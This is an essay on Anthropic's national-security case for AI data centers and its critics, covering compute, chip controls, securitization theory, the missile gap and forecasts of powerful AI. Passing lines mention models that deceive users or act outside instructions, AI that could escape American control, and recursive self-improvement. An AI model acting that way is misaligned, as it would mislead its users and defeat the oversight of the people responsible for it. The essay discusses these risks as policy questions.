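# The national-security race with China as a justification for building AI data centers: Anthropic's case and its critics

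## Frontier labs, computing power and appeals to national security

The national-security case for AI data centers is that the United States must quickly build more of them, along with the power plants and transmission lines to supply them, because China could otherwise overtake it in artificial intelligence. Several American AI companies make this case, including Anthropic. Since 2025, Anthropic has asked the federal government to open federal land to data centers, shorten environmental reviews and speed up grid connections, citing competition with China as a main reason. Critics answer that a company that depends on computing power stands to gain when officials treat its expansion as a service to the country. The dispute is over whether the appeal to national security presents a company's commercial growth as a patriotic duty and whether it shields that growth from scrutiny.

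Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and started the company in 2021 because they worried that advanced AI could be dangerous and believed that people with that worry should be among those building it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. It also sells its models, under the name Claude, to consumers, businesses and governments. In 2026 it raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion and confidentially filed a draft of the paperwork required for a public share offering. It therefore has both safety and commercial reasons to want more data centers, and an outsider reading its policy papers cannot easily tell which reasons explain its position.

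### Compute, gigawatts and chip controls

A model like Claude is a very large set of numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model does well at predicting its training data and, later, at the tasks its makers care about. Thousands of specialised chips work on this in parallel for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model. Every time a customer asks Claude a question, chips in a data center calculate the reply. People in the field call the computing power used for training and inference "compute".

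Compute matters so much because of what researchers call scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves fairly predictably as its makers use more computing power and data. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes most past gains in capability simply to using more compute. It adds that better algorithms also improve models, but researchers find them by running experiments that use up chips, so the lab with more compute should also discover more. Few people in the field doubt that compute has driven progress so far, but it is harder to say how many months of advantage a given amount of extra compute provides.

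Chips need a great deal of electricity, so companies describe their largest data centers by power draw, often in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Anthropic forecast in *Build AI in America* (2025) that American labs would need 20 to 25 GW for training by 2028, roughly twice New York City's peak demand. It expected to need a 5 GW site for a single model that year, which would draw 40 to 50 percent as much power as the whole city at its peak. It also forecast that inference, the everyday use of AI, including use that customers pay for, would take at least as much power as training, and so at least half of the total.

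Washington's main tool for holding China back is export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them to Chinese buyers. Anthropic wants the government to tighten these controls. They cover sales but not remote use, so a Chinese company can rent time on restricted chips in another country. According to Anthropic, the *Financial Times* has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Export controls can also apply to AI models. In June 2026, as Fried recounts in an article for the Hudson Institute, Washington temporarily placed them on Anthropic's own frontier models.

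A follower can also get around a shortage of chips by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's models without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), executives of Anthropic and OpenAI took this complaint to Washington privately in the summer of 2026, while Chinese companies were releasing strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, was the largest open-weight model in the world. If distillation works as well as the American labs say, some of the benefit of a new American data center goes to the competitor it was meant to outpace.

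### What the word "race" joins together

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces these fears from that plan onward and suggests they may rest on a misreading of China's priorities. By 2025 the framing was standard in the industry. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this line as evidence of how thoroughly the companies had adopted the language of national security.

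In its 2026 paper, Anthropic objects that "race" suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it prefers to speak of a continuing contest for advantage. Its own usage is inconsistent, since the same paper calls the pursuit of AI leadership largely "a race for compute", and Anthropic opened a 2025 statement on energy with the need to win "the AI race". The distinction matters because a sprint to a finish line could justify exceptional measures for a few years, but in a contest without an end nobody can say when those measures should lapse.

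Under either name, people tend to run four claims together:

1. The United States and China compete in AI.
2. It matters a great deal that the United States stays ahead.
3. Staying ahead requires many more data centers and power plants on American soil, soon.
4. The need is pressing enough to justify exceptions from the normal rules on land use, environmental review, grid access or the safety of models.

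A reader can accept the first two without accepting the rest, because a country can keep a lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding itself up. The three recommendations in Anthropic's own 2026 paper, for example, are to close the loopholes in chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. None of them involves power plants or permits. The case for building therefore has to rest on an estimate of how much power frontier training will need and how much the country will otherwise have. Even a sound estimate would support building by the country as a whole but would not by itself justify any particular company's site.

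The case for making exceptions to the rules for data centers also needs its own support, beyond the case for building them. An agency that takes too long over permits can hire more reviewers, and a developer can choose a site where the neighbors agree. Anyone who argues that exceptions are necessary must identify the rules that are in the way and show that such remedies would come too late. Rhetoric about China usually lacks this detail.

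### Securitization theory

In international relations, securitization is the process by which an issue moves from ordinary politics to emergency. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), who introduced the term in *Security*, argued that people turn an issue into a security issue by declaring that it threatens the survival of something and getting others to agree, so security is not an inherent property of a problem. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of terrorism, which governments have used since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, although traffic kills many more people every year.

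The process begins when someone with standing, typically a minister or another member of a political, military or economic elite, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survive is in danger. The endangered thing, called the referent object, may be a state, an industry, a nation's identity or an ecosystem. The relevant audience for the declaration can be the general public or a small circle of officials. If that audience accepts it, steps that would normally be unacceptable become legitimate. If not, the declaration is only an attempt, called a securitizing move.

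In the case of data centers, company executives and the officials who agree with them declare the threat. Anthropic and OpenAI each employ a head of national security policy, and Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* introduces a podcast in which both discussed competition with China. The referent object is the security of the United States and, in Anthropic's version, democratic government more widely. The audience that has to accept the threat claim is the president, Congress and the federal agencies. The measures include the use of federal land so that developers can avoid state and local zoning. The people who will live next to the data centers are mostly outside that audience.

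A second complication, specific to AI, is that much of the literature concerns fear of the technology itself. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines twenty-five American speech acts that present AI as a security issue deserving exceptional treatment, and *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) treats talk of existential risk as a means of mobilising regulators. Fear of falling behind in AI has the opposite effect, encouraging fewer rules and more building. Anthropic voices both fears, sometimes in the same document, so the word "securitization" on its own does not show whether the company's influence favours more regulation or less.

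The theory also can't be used to determine whether a threat is real. Floyd's *Security and the Environment* quotes the 1998 book, which expressly refuses to look behind the declaration of a threat because doing so would turn its approach into a theory of misperception. Saying that Anthropic securitizes AI therefore doesn't refute Anthropic. Some threats deserve to be securitized, and some scholars want climate change to be.

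The theory's requirement of extraordinary measures fits data centers poorly, because Anthropic mostly requests faster action under existing federal law, not suspension of the law. Floyd has argued in a separate article for dropping both the approving audience and the existential threat from the definition. Her criteria are that someone acts and that those who declared the threat use it to justify the action. That definition suits the case better, but it also covers the many routine statutes that mention national security in their opening lines, so it explains very little.

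### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans falsely believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. This belief supported an American buildup. Historians can now trace the whole sequence of events because the archives have opened.

The idea of a missile gap began with forecasts. In late 1957, shortly after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Air Force intelligence expected 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the CIA expected 100, according to Greg Thielmann in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Fred Kaplan, a speaker in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, recalled that analysts had earlier predicted a "bomber gap" of 500 Soviet aircraft. When CIA economists worked out that Soviet factories could not be producing nearly that many,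 those who believed the prediction concluded that Moscow must be building missiles instead, and they applied the same figure of 500 to missiles.

Politicians then declared a threat to survival. John F. Kennedy, then a senator running for president, told the Senate that this was "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival", as Time's *Defense* later reported. At a hearing in 1960, CIA director Allen Dulles refused to disclose the latest secret estimate. Senator Stuart Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12 instead. The next day's *New York Times*, John Prados told the same panel, reported that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage. Spy-plane photographs gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt all this, but he could not cite them without revealing the flights.

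The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960 and had four in 1961. Thielmann notes that the United States never had fewer deployed missiles than the Soviet Union during this period. In a September 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate*, reproduced by the Office of the Historian, the intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

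The buildup continued despite the correction. Kaplan writes that senior officials understood there was no gap in about March 1961; Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, dates definitive proof to a satellite mission late that year. The administration later ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles. According to Kaplan, the White House had wanted 600, the Joint Chiefs of Staff 2,000 and the Strategic Air Command, which would operate them, 10,000. When Kennedy asked his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, why he had settled on 1,000, McNamara said he could not get the Chiefs any lower.

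Self-interest seems to explain some of the alarm over the missile gap, but people can gain from a threat and still sincerely believe in it. The Air Force's budget grew with the Soviet force it predicted. Thielmann argues that the experts who judge a threat often belong to bodies that benefit from the most alarming answer. He adds that the early forecasts gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build, and the public took it for the number it would build. But the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the estimates as reasonable although wrong, and Soviet leaders were trying hard to mislead. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. McNamara, on a secret White House recording, blamed "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon".

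The missile gap is also weaker evidence about threat claims in general than its frequent retelling suggests. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States went on to underestimate Soviet deployments for far longer than the roughly three years of the missile gap, and that the memory of that one famous exaggeration had helped to hide the later underestimates. A company with an interest in a threat may still have its numbers right, though that interest is a reason to check them.

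The missile gap is an imperfect parallel to AI. Kennedy claimed that America was behind, while Anthropic says America is ahead and could lengthen its lead. In 1960 only secret services could count missiles. Anyone can now test a released Chinese model, but not an unreleased one, and outsiders have trouble counting China's chips. Washington paid for the Minuteman missile through the defense budget, and no one had to set aside environmental or planning law to get it. The case shows how a claimed gap can support construction that outlasts the claim, but it is little guide to exceptions from normal rules.

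### Duty, shield and three objects of scrutiny

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* makes a strong version of the charge that security talk protects AI companies. It argues that the arms-race framing wins the companies state patronage and shields them from regulation, because it makes calls for accountability look harmful to the national interest. That is plausible, but "accountability" covers several things here, and evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

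Scrutiny of AI companies can concern three separate matters, which are the safety of their models, the local effects of their data centers and the pace of development. Legislators, government testers and outside evaluators examine whether a model helps someone make a weapon, deceives its users or acts outside its instructions. Zoning boards, utility commissions, environmental reviewers and the courts deal with noise, water, exhaust from gas turbines and household electricity bills. Hardly any public office is responsible for asking how fast companies should train stronger systems. A company may sincerely invite scrutiny of its models while trying to get around a county planning board.

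A company that builds data centers because customers will pay for the result needs no duty to build them. The national-security framing creates such a duty when officials or executives present a failure to build as a failure towards the country, when the government takes on cost or risk for that stated reason, and when construction continues beyond what paying demand would support. Chatham House sees a possibility of the last kind. Large cloud companies spent over $300 billion on data centers and other infrastructure in 2025 and investors are growing sceptical, but treating the AI race as a security matter may keep spending high for longer. Company statements alone would be weak evidence that the framing has created a duty, because they show only an attempt to create one. An argument about training the most advanced models also does not automatically cover the half of the electricity used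 for inference, although Anthropic does argue that wide adoption of AI is part of the contest. If advocates named an amount of capacity that was enough, or backed security measures that cost them money, that would be evidence against a manufactured duty.

It is harder to show that the China argument served as a shield, because governments loosen rules for many reasons, including jobs, tax revenue and a general dislike of regulation. The evidence would have to include a decision that reduced scrutiny, decision-makers who cited China in making it, and some reason to think they would have decided otherwise without that argument. A comparison with a project that needed similar permits but had no geopolitical justification, such as a factory or a port, can help establish the third point.

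Strong evidence that talk of a race with China has weakened model safety would be a testing or disclosure requirement that legislators dropped, delayed or overrode, citing Chinese competition as the reason. Safety rules that passed when such talk was most intense would be evidence against this, especially if the companies promoting the race argument had supported them. Anthropic itself warns that in a neck-and-neck race governments might hesitate to regulate AI for fear of falling behind. It concludes that the lead over China should be longer, but a critic could equally conclude that people should talk less about the race.

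Officials shield data centers from accountability for their local effects when they invoke national security to skip questions in a review, bypass the zoning board or pass the cost of new power lines to households. A faster review doesn't have this effect if the agency answers the same questions in half the time because it has twice the staff, and residents keep their hearing and their right to sue.

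The pace of development is the hardest of the three to test, because there is rarely a formal decision to examine. Evidence for the charge would be officials or executives dismissing a proposal to slow down by saying that China would not slow down, without weighing what the proposal would achieve. A company could rebut the charge by stating in advance the conditions under which it would pause, and then pausing when those conditions arose, even with a competitor close behind.

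### Anthropic's main statements, 2024 to 2026

- October 2024: *Machines of Loving Grace*, essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive
- January 2025: *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, essay by Amodei
- March 2025: response to the federal request for information on an AI Action Plan
- July 2025: Anthropic's statement at the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit
- July 21, 2025: *Build AI in America*
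- January 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology*, essay by Amodei
- May 14, 2026: *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*

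## The argument that democracies must lead in AI

Anthropic's case for American leadership combines forecasts about the technology with claims about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and about who will write the rules. It is spread over a policy paper and several essays by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. Powerful AI, meaning systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work on their own for long periods, will probably arrive within a few years. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, that it is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two.
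2. It can shift the military balance between nations and automate repression. Anthropic makes both claims in *2028*, its policy paper of May 2026.
3. The CCP is the only authoritarian power near the frontier. In the same paper, Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs pursuing it.
4. Whoever leads shapes the rules. Anthropic writes that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is created will shape the norms for developing and using it.
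5. Therefore democracies must lead, in both the development and the deployment of AI.
6. A national lead consists in the growth of private American labs. Anthropic relies on this step without arguing for it.

The conclusion that democracies must lead also depends on judging that this technology is safer with elected governments than with the CCP. Anthropic makes this value judgment openly.

The Institute for Law & AI traces the reasoning of other race advocates to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model came close to American ones in January 2025. By its account, they thought America was comfortably ahead, took DeepSeek as proof that it was not, and concluded that America must race harder or face disaster. Amodei was making his case before R1 appeared, and he saw the model as an unsurprising point on a curve of falling costs. Evidence that DeepSeek is weaker than people feared would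 therefore do little to undermine his argument.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, challenges the argument more directly. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and disputes seven of its assumptions. Four of these bear directly on the steps above: those about timing, the spread of new technology, China's record of adoption and the choice between two futures.

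### From "entente" to "coalition"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about curing disease and ending poverty, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, a policy research organisation. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and denying or delaying adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use this advantage to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become so isolated that they would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' dominance at the end of the Cold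 War. Tegmark, a physicist who writes on AI risk, reported that the strategy was gaining support in American and allied national-security and technology circles.

In January 2025 the emphasis moved to American leadership and chips. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion article, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, urged the incoming administration to secure a historic advantage for the United States and "the free world". Later that month, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that if China obtained millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent and capital to military uses. If China did not obtain the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. He added in a footnote that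 the aim was to prevent military dominance, not to deny China advances in medicine or science.

Amodei explained why he favored chip controls in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He thought the United States would have to speed up its own development somewhat, but the faster it moved, the less time it would have to be careful. Chip controls would partly avoid that trade-off by slowing China down.

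By 2026, Amodei's lists of measures were longer but no longer included fast scaling. In January, he proposed in *The Adolescence of Technology* to stop selling chips, chipmaking tools and data centers to the CCP, to supply AI to democracies' defense and intelligence agencies, and to set firm limits on how democracies use AI against their own people. In June, he outlined a "global coalition" whose members would share chips with one another, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. It would start with democracies, admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally grow to include the whole world. The strategy now relies mainly on controlling who gets the chips. Anthropic requested power plants and permits after the original strategy but before these proposals, and the security rationale for those requests rests on fast scaling, the part of the strategy Amodei has since written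 about least.

The word "entente" also drew criticism. An article in *Current Affairs*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, recalls the alliances before the First World War, which turned a local conflict into a general one by drawing in every ally. It also faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which then arms in response. The objection is strong because Amodei openly sought military superiority and the isolation of adversaries in his 2024 essay.

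Amodei told ChinaTalk that the two countries will race by default. Western companies can all be brought under one law, he said, but no such authority exists over Washington and Beijing. He favored trying to cooperate but doubted that it would achieve much. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked his September 2026 essay, which asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment. This reaction fits the security dilemma, but only loosely, because a government that wants those chips would probably have objected anyway.

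### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two versions of 2028. In the favorable one, American officials have closed the loopholes in chip controls, disrupted distillation and encouraged the use of AI at home and abroad. China's chipmakers are still years behind because they cannot obtain or service the most advanced machinery. American models lead by one to two years, and every lab at the frontier is American. When one of them releases a much more capable model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese firms find customers only in a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies and talented researchers, who extend it, and it gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

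In the unfavorable scenario, officials have left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese labs are only a few months behind. Beijing's "AI+" program has spread AI through industry and government so well that China gets more out of slightly weaker models than America gets out of better ones. Military hackers using AI have gained access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centers across much of the world, especially in poorer countries. Their older chips and cheap models are good enough for most customers, and the CCP gains influence over those markets.

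The difference between the two outcomes is how much access China has to American chips and models. Neither the scenarios nor the paper's recommendations cover the supply of electricity to American data centers, so the scenarios support export controls much more directly than a data center buildout.

The unfavorable scenario is also closer to the present than its tone suggests. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead, and in this scenario they are still a few months ahead two years later. The post introducing the paper warns that China could overtake America, but China never does so in the scenario. The harm comes from China's quicker adoption, hacking and cheap exports, and a longer American lead in model quality would only partly prevent it.

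Ding calls the two scenarios a false choice between supporting Anthropic's leadership and accepting authoritarian rule. That overstates what Anthropic wrote, since the paper presents the scenarios as hypothetical illustrations. But its recommendations explicitly aim for the favorable scenario, and it doesn't test them against any third possibility. For example, powerful AI could arrive well after 2028, the two governments could stay level and agree on limits, or America could win its lead and then misuse it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises the possibility that AI strong enough to decide the contest would escape American control as well. Amodei wrote at length about loss of control and abuse by democracies four months before the paper appeared. Ding's objection therefore succeeds against the paper's case for its policies, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has overlooked the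 other futures.

### The moving deadline

Anthropic's forecasts for the arrival of powerful AI have changed over time:

| Date | Text | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | As early as 2026, possibly much later |
| January 2025 | Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | A decent chance within one to two years, a very strong chance within a few |
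| May 2026 | Anthropic, *2028* | By 2028 |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two |

Ding has heard since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away, and he asks why Anthropic's date went from 2026 to 2028. The May paper is weak evidence of a shift, because Anthropic expects transformative AI to *have arrived* by 2028, which is compatible with arrival in 2026 or 2027. The June essay is better evidence. Counted from its publication, "a year or two" means mid-2027 to mid-2028, and the middle of that range is about a year later than the middle of the range Amodei gave in January 2025. About seventeen months had passed in the meantime. The forecast has slipped, then, but not as fast as the calendar has advanced, so "always two years away" is unfair to it. (Both ranges are loose, and a comparison of their midpoints can't bear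 much weight.)

How soon AI will change national power affects which drawbacks of a policy matter. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over ten to fifteen years, but he called that span "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. Ding replies that if AI changes national power only after a decade or more, the drawbacks of export controls become serious, because the controls may push China to build its own chip industry and rearrange its supply chains so that later controls would not affect it. Similarly, building data centers in a hurry costs more and leaves less time for review, which is easier to justify if a few months could be decisive.

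The deadline is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's objection to the word "race", which it says wrongly suggests a finish line. An ongoing contest has no obvious last chance, yet Anthropic writes in the same paper that policymakers' decisions this year will determine the future of transformative AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes this as a make-or-break question for Washington. The two positions are consistent only if an early lead grows by itself, so that a country that falls behind in 2027 can't recover in 2032.

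The forecast of powerful AI within a few years holds up well as a possibility that governments should plan for. Amodei hedges it more than his critics allow, and he wrote in January 2026 that nothing in his essay was meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. In September, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he also sees unreleased models, and he was using the claim to argue for slower progress. The forecast is much weaker as a deadline that justifies haste, because it has already moved once.

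### Weeks or decades

Anthropic writes that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can use that ability in the field in "weeks, not years". It points out that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate unmanned vehicles. According to Ding, Anthropic's source for the timescale discusses the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated how much drones use AI even in that war.

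Ding's broader objection comes from economic history. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examined more than ten general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, eventually change most industries, and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity transformed armed forces gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. If AI follows the same course, the country with the best model in 2028 will gain little from it before its rival has one just as good.

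Anthropic's best reply is that AI, unlike electricity, could do research on itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Amodei wrote at the same time that AI models might be only one or two years from building the next generation without human help. A lab that reached this point would use each improvement to make the next one sooner, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, and its competitors might never catch up.

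Ding concedes that self-improvement could make AI different, but points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor output, and their jobs changed from programming to designing environments for AI agents and monitoring the agents. He argues that an entire economy or army would need far longer to adjust. One reader, who had learned a lot from the book, replied that the essay was still dismissive of self-improvement and that this was an analytical mistake.

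The reader has a point, because technologies that could not improve themselves are a poor guide to one that can. But self-improvement speeds up invention, and Ding's evidence is about adoption. Adoption would speed up only if AI did much of the work of fitting itself into existing systems and rewriting the procedures around them. Powerful AI as Amodei defines it could do some of this, since it would use a computer as a remote employee does. But in October 2024 he also listed obstacles that intelligence removes only slowly or not at all, such as the speed of experiments and hardware, missing data, laws and people's habits. He therefore expected AI's work on improving AI to have a smaller effect than readers might imagine.

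How quickly a lead in AI would matter therefore depends on what the AI is used for. Hacking best supports Anthropic's case, because software spreads by copying. With early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it against American infrastructure. Ding sees "some validity" in this, because Chinese rules on software flaws might require a lab to report them to the government first, though the scope of the rules is unclear. He is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and the Firefox result is an example of defense. There is good evidence that AI can affect cybersecurity quickly, but not that it would give the leading country a decisive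 advantage.

Anthropic's argument is harder to make for conventional military power. In June 2026 Amodei compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War. Even in its favorable scenario, Anthropic hopes for a lead of less than three years. Amodei also imagined 100 million AI "geniuses", with ten million assigned to drone manufacture and ten million to weapons research, but drones still need factories, minerals and transport. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when a country's industry, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Anthropic does not answer this in detail in its texts. Nobody has shown that a gap of several months would be dangerous, though a large gap plausibly could be.

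Anthropic argues that dictators' power to repress is limited because they need people to carry out their orders, and some refuse. AI that could watch everyone, identify dissenters and direct armed drones would remove this limit. In Xinjiang, state security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. Ding, too, thinks people should be concerned about AI surveillance.

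But this danger depends little on which country is ahead, because a government can repress its citizens with an older model. Amodei accepts much of this, writing that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China and that evenly matched powers could each repress their own populations. He hopes that democracies with superior AI could weaken autocracies from the inside or offer people AI services that censors cannot block. The threat of automated repression is a good reason to keep chips and surveillance tools from the Chinese government, but building data centers in the United States would do very little to reduce it.

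### What China would do with comparable AI

Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that China is the only authoritarian country with labs near the frontier. Amodei notes that other undemocratic countries host large data centers, often built by companies from democracies, and that the host governments could seize them. But developing a model is much harder than running one, so he considers these countries a lesser risk than China.

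In January 2025 Amodei predicted that China would get more military benefit than America from equally good AI, and in 2026 Anthropic's unfavorable scenario gave China the same advantage. Ding disputes this, pointing to China's "diffusion deficit", its weak record of spreading new technology beyond the leading firms. For example, China has strong cloud computing companies, but its cloud adoption rate across all businesses is half that of the United States. In a forthcoming paper he finds that China also lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently between military and civilian industry.

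This evidence counts against a general Chinese advantage in using AI. Anthropic cites Beijing's AI+ initiative and could argue that the past does not predict what a determined national program will achieve, but the program's existence does not show that it works. The evidence is less relevant to surveillance, because it averages across millions of businesses, including small manufacturers that still keep records on paper, while a security service is a single customer with a large budget and a strong motive. China could use AI against dissidents quickly even if its economy adopts the technology slowly. The claim that the CCP is uniquely placed to misuse frontier AI therefore still stands, but the claim that it would win from a position of parity has little support.

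Anthropic also leaves out part of Amodei's view when it focuses on the CCP. When he ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power, he put the CCP first, democracies with strong AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centers third and AI companies fourth. He suggested that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. On that view, an American lead is safe only with strong limits at home, and the May 2026 paper barely mentions such limits.

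### Rules, norms and who sets them

Anthropic asserts that the place where advanced AI is built will determine its rules and norms, but it gives little evidence for this. Its best example is the export of Chinese surveillance technology, which it says has helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

Ding thinks this argument repeats an old error. American officials once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. The United States led in the technology but could not control its political effects. Ding cites the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that Chinese-style internet infrastructure is equally unlikely to make governments repressive if they are not already inclined that way. Amodei's 2024 essay supports the comparison, since he wrote in it that the internet might favor authoritarian rule after all.

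National AI systems are also less separate than Anthropic's scenarios imply. The American company Perplexity lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove censorship. Anyone who can retrain a model can change the values its makers gave it. This weakens the idea that Chinese models carry Chinese norms wherever they are used. But most users will never retrain a model, and Beijing could still pressure a government that depends on Huawei's data centers.

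It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the first company to build a very capable model, along with the government that has authority over it, decides who gets access and on what terms. Anthropic did this when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners before anyone else. Such control gives them real power while the model has no equal, but setting lasting norms for the world would take much more.

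### Parity or a lead

These premises support the conclusion that democracies must keep up in AI, which is weaker than Anthropic's conclusion that they should be far ahead. If only powerful AI can defend against powerful AI, as Amodei argues, then democracies need it. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression.

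The case for a lead depends on AI improving itself. Amodei fears a "runaway advantage", in which the country that first has AI building better AI extends its lead until no one can catch up. A balance of power would then be unstable, and being a few months ahead at the right moment could matter enormously. Without such self-improvement, a lead is useful but temporary, as with most technologies. (Anthropic also argues that a close race would discourage caution, but that concerns safety more than Chinese power.) How much of Anthropic's argument a reader accepts should therefore depend largely on how likely they think a runaway advantage is. It is a serious possibility, and the evidence for it is stronger in 2026 than in 2024, but no one has yet observed a lab's lead growing beyond recovery in this way.

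The word "lead" also needs to be defined more clearly. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. Anthropic lists four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and political stability during the economic transition. It gives a figure only for the first, so nobody could tell when the country had done enough on the other three.

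### From the country's lead to the company's growth

The argument usually shifts between nation and company within a sentence. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail", where "we" means the democracies. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic counts American labs' revenue and financing as national advantages. On three of the paper's four fronts, all except political stability, an American lab improves the country's position by building a better model or signing up more customers.

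This kind of argument predates Anthropic. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, that limits on technologies like facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

Private companies build America's frontier models, so an American lead in the near future will have to come from them, and the money they earn pays for the chips they train on. But a company can grow without increasing the national lead. If three labs each train a model of about the same ability, they use roughly three times as much electricity as one lab would, while the country's lead depends on the best of the three models. A lab can also double its sales of office assistants without changing the military balance. And if thieves steal a lab's best model, the lab's growth has helped America's rival.

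Anthropic itself has given reasons to keep them apart. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first, and gave Anthropic's refusal to serve firms majority-owned by Chinese entities as an example. Such a duty restricts a company's growth. In January 2026 Amodei called for a lot of scrutiny of how AI companies are governed, and in June he compared the danger of AI companies' power to that of the East India Company, which took on some of the functions of a state.

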